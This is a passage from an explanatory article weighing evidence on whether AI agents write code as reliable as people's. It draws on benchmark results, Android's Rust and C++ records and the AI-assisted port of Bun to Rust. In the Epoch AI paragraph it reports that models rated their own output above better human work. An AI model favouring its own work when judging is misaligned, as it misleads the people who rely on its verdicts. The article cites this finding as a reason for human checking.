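The choice of tasks put Opus at a disadvantage. Improta and colleagues picked tasks on which code from at least two older models had triggered several warnings of the same kind. If AI models share weaknesses, such tasks are harder for Opus than for people. A random sample of tasks would probably show a smaller security gap between Opus and people, and Opus might even do better than people on quality.

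A newer test, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%. This score isn't comparable to the 67.9% from .NET, because maintainers there chose tasks that suited the agent and often finished the work themselves.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, not all of them programming. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reports that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason to distrust comparisons judged by an AI model unless people have checked the verdicts, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did.

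### How much of the difference is due to Rust

Google's Android team has written both Rust and C++ for years, so its records allow a comparison of the two languages with largely the same developers. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines in Android's older C and C++ code. In roughly 5 million lines of Rust, the team had found one potential vulnerability, a buffer overflow in an image library, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, or 5,000 times fewer.

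A rate based on a single case is very uncertain, but even five cases would give only one per million lines. The bigger problem is that attackers and researchers have spent many years looking for vulnerabilities in the C and C++ code, while most of the Rust is recent. The true ratio may therefore be well below 5,000, though age alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The figures for everyday development are a better guide to overall reliability because they include faults unrelated to memory. For medium and large changes, the team rolled back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in review. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Google's Android developers, many of whom write both languages. Some of the gap may still come from differences in the work, if Rust changes more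 often go into new components and C++ changes into old, complicated ones.

An effect this large can hide the fact that an AI writes less reliable code than people would in the same language. Suppose a company replaces its C++ with AI-written Rust and then rolls back half as many changes as before. If Rust written by its own programmers would have cut rollbacks to a quarter of the earlier number, the AI's changes are failing twice as often as theirs would have. The company is still better off, but the improvement comes from switching to Rust.

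Rust will probably benefit Bun less than it benefits Android. About 4% of the Rust code in both projects is inside unsafe blocks, but Android's developers aim to wrap such code in safe interfaces and review it with extra care. Bun's agents copied the structure of the Zig code, and some of the interfaces they marked as safe, such as `PathString`, weren't.

### Bun's 128 fixed bugs and 19 regressions

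Subtracting 19 from 128 doesn't give the port's net effect on the number of bugs in Bun, because the two counts cover different things. Jarred Sumner counted 128 bugs that still occur in version 1.3.14, the last Zig release, but no longer occur in the Rust version. The 19 are faults that the port introduced and that someone had noticed by 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, when the Rust version was available only inside Claude Code and as a preview.

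The 128 also include repairs the team made after the translation. The team improved its leak detector to track every allocation outside JavaScript and fixed every leak the tool could find. It also went through 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed bugs fuzzing had found in the parsers. Much of this work was possible in Zig too, and the team would have fixed some of the same bugs if it had spent those weeks on the old code.

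Some of the fixes did come from Rust itself. For example, its automatic clean-up removed several leaks in error handling. The team had tried to fix the bundler's memory leak in Zig but didn't merge the change, partly because the lack of automatic clean-up made it harder to be confident that the fix was right.

The bugs aren't equally serious either. The 128 range from crashes to help text in the wrong colour, and the 19 include a crash and a stray letter on the screen. A regression is often worse for users than an old bug of the same kind, because they may have learned to avoid the old bug, while the regression breaks something they rely on.

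All 19 regressions were already fixed when Sumner published the figures, but the port may have introduced others that nobody had found. If users had found half of the regressions by July, there were 38 in total. The regressions would outnumber the 128 fixes only if users had found fewer than 15% of the regressions. That seems unlikely, since the port had passed Bun's whole test suite and had been running inside Claude Code for three weeks, but it is still possible for a program with so many rarely used features.

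The Rust version is probably more reliable overall than the Zig version, especially for long-running programs that used to leak memory. This is little evidence of whether AI or people write more reliable code. Programmers porting Bun by hand would have gained the same automatic clean-up from Rust, and some might well have also put a necessary call inside a `debug_assert!`.
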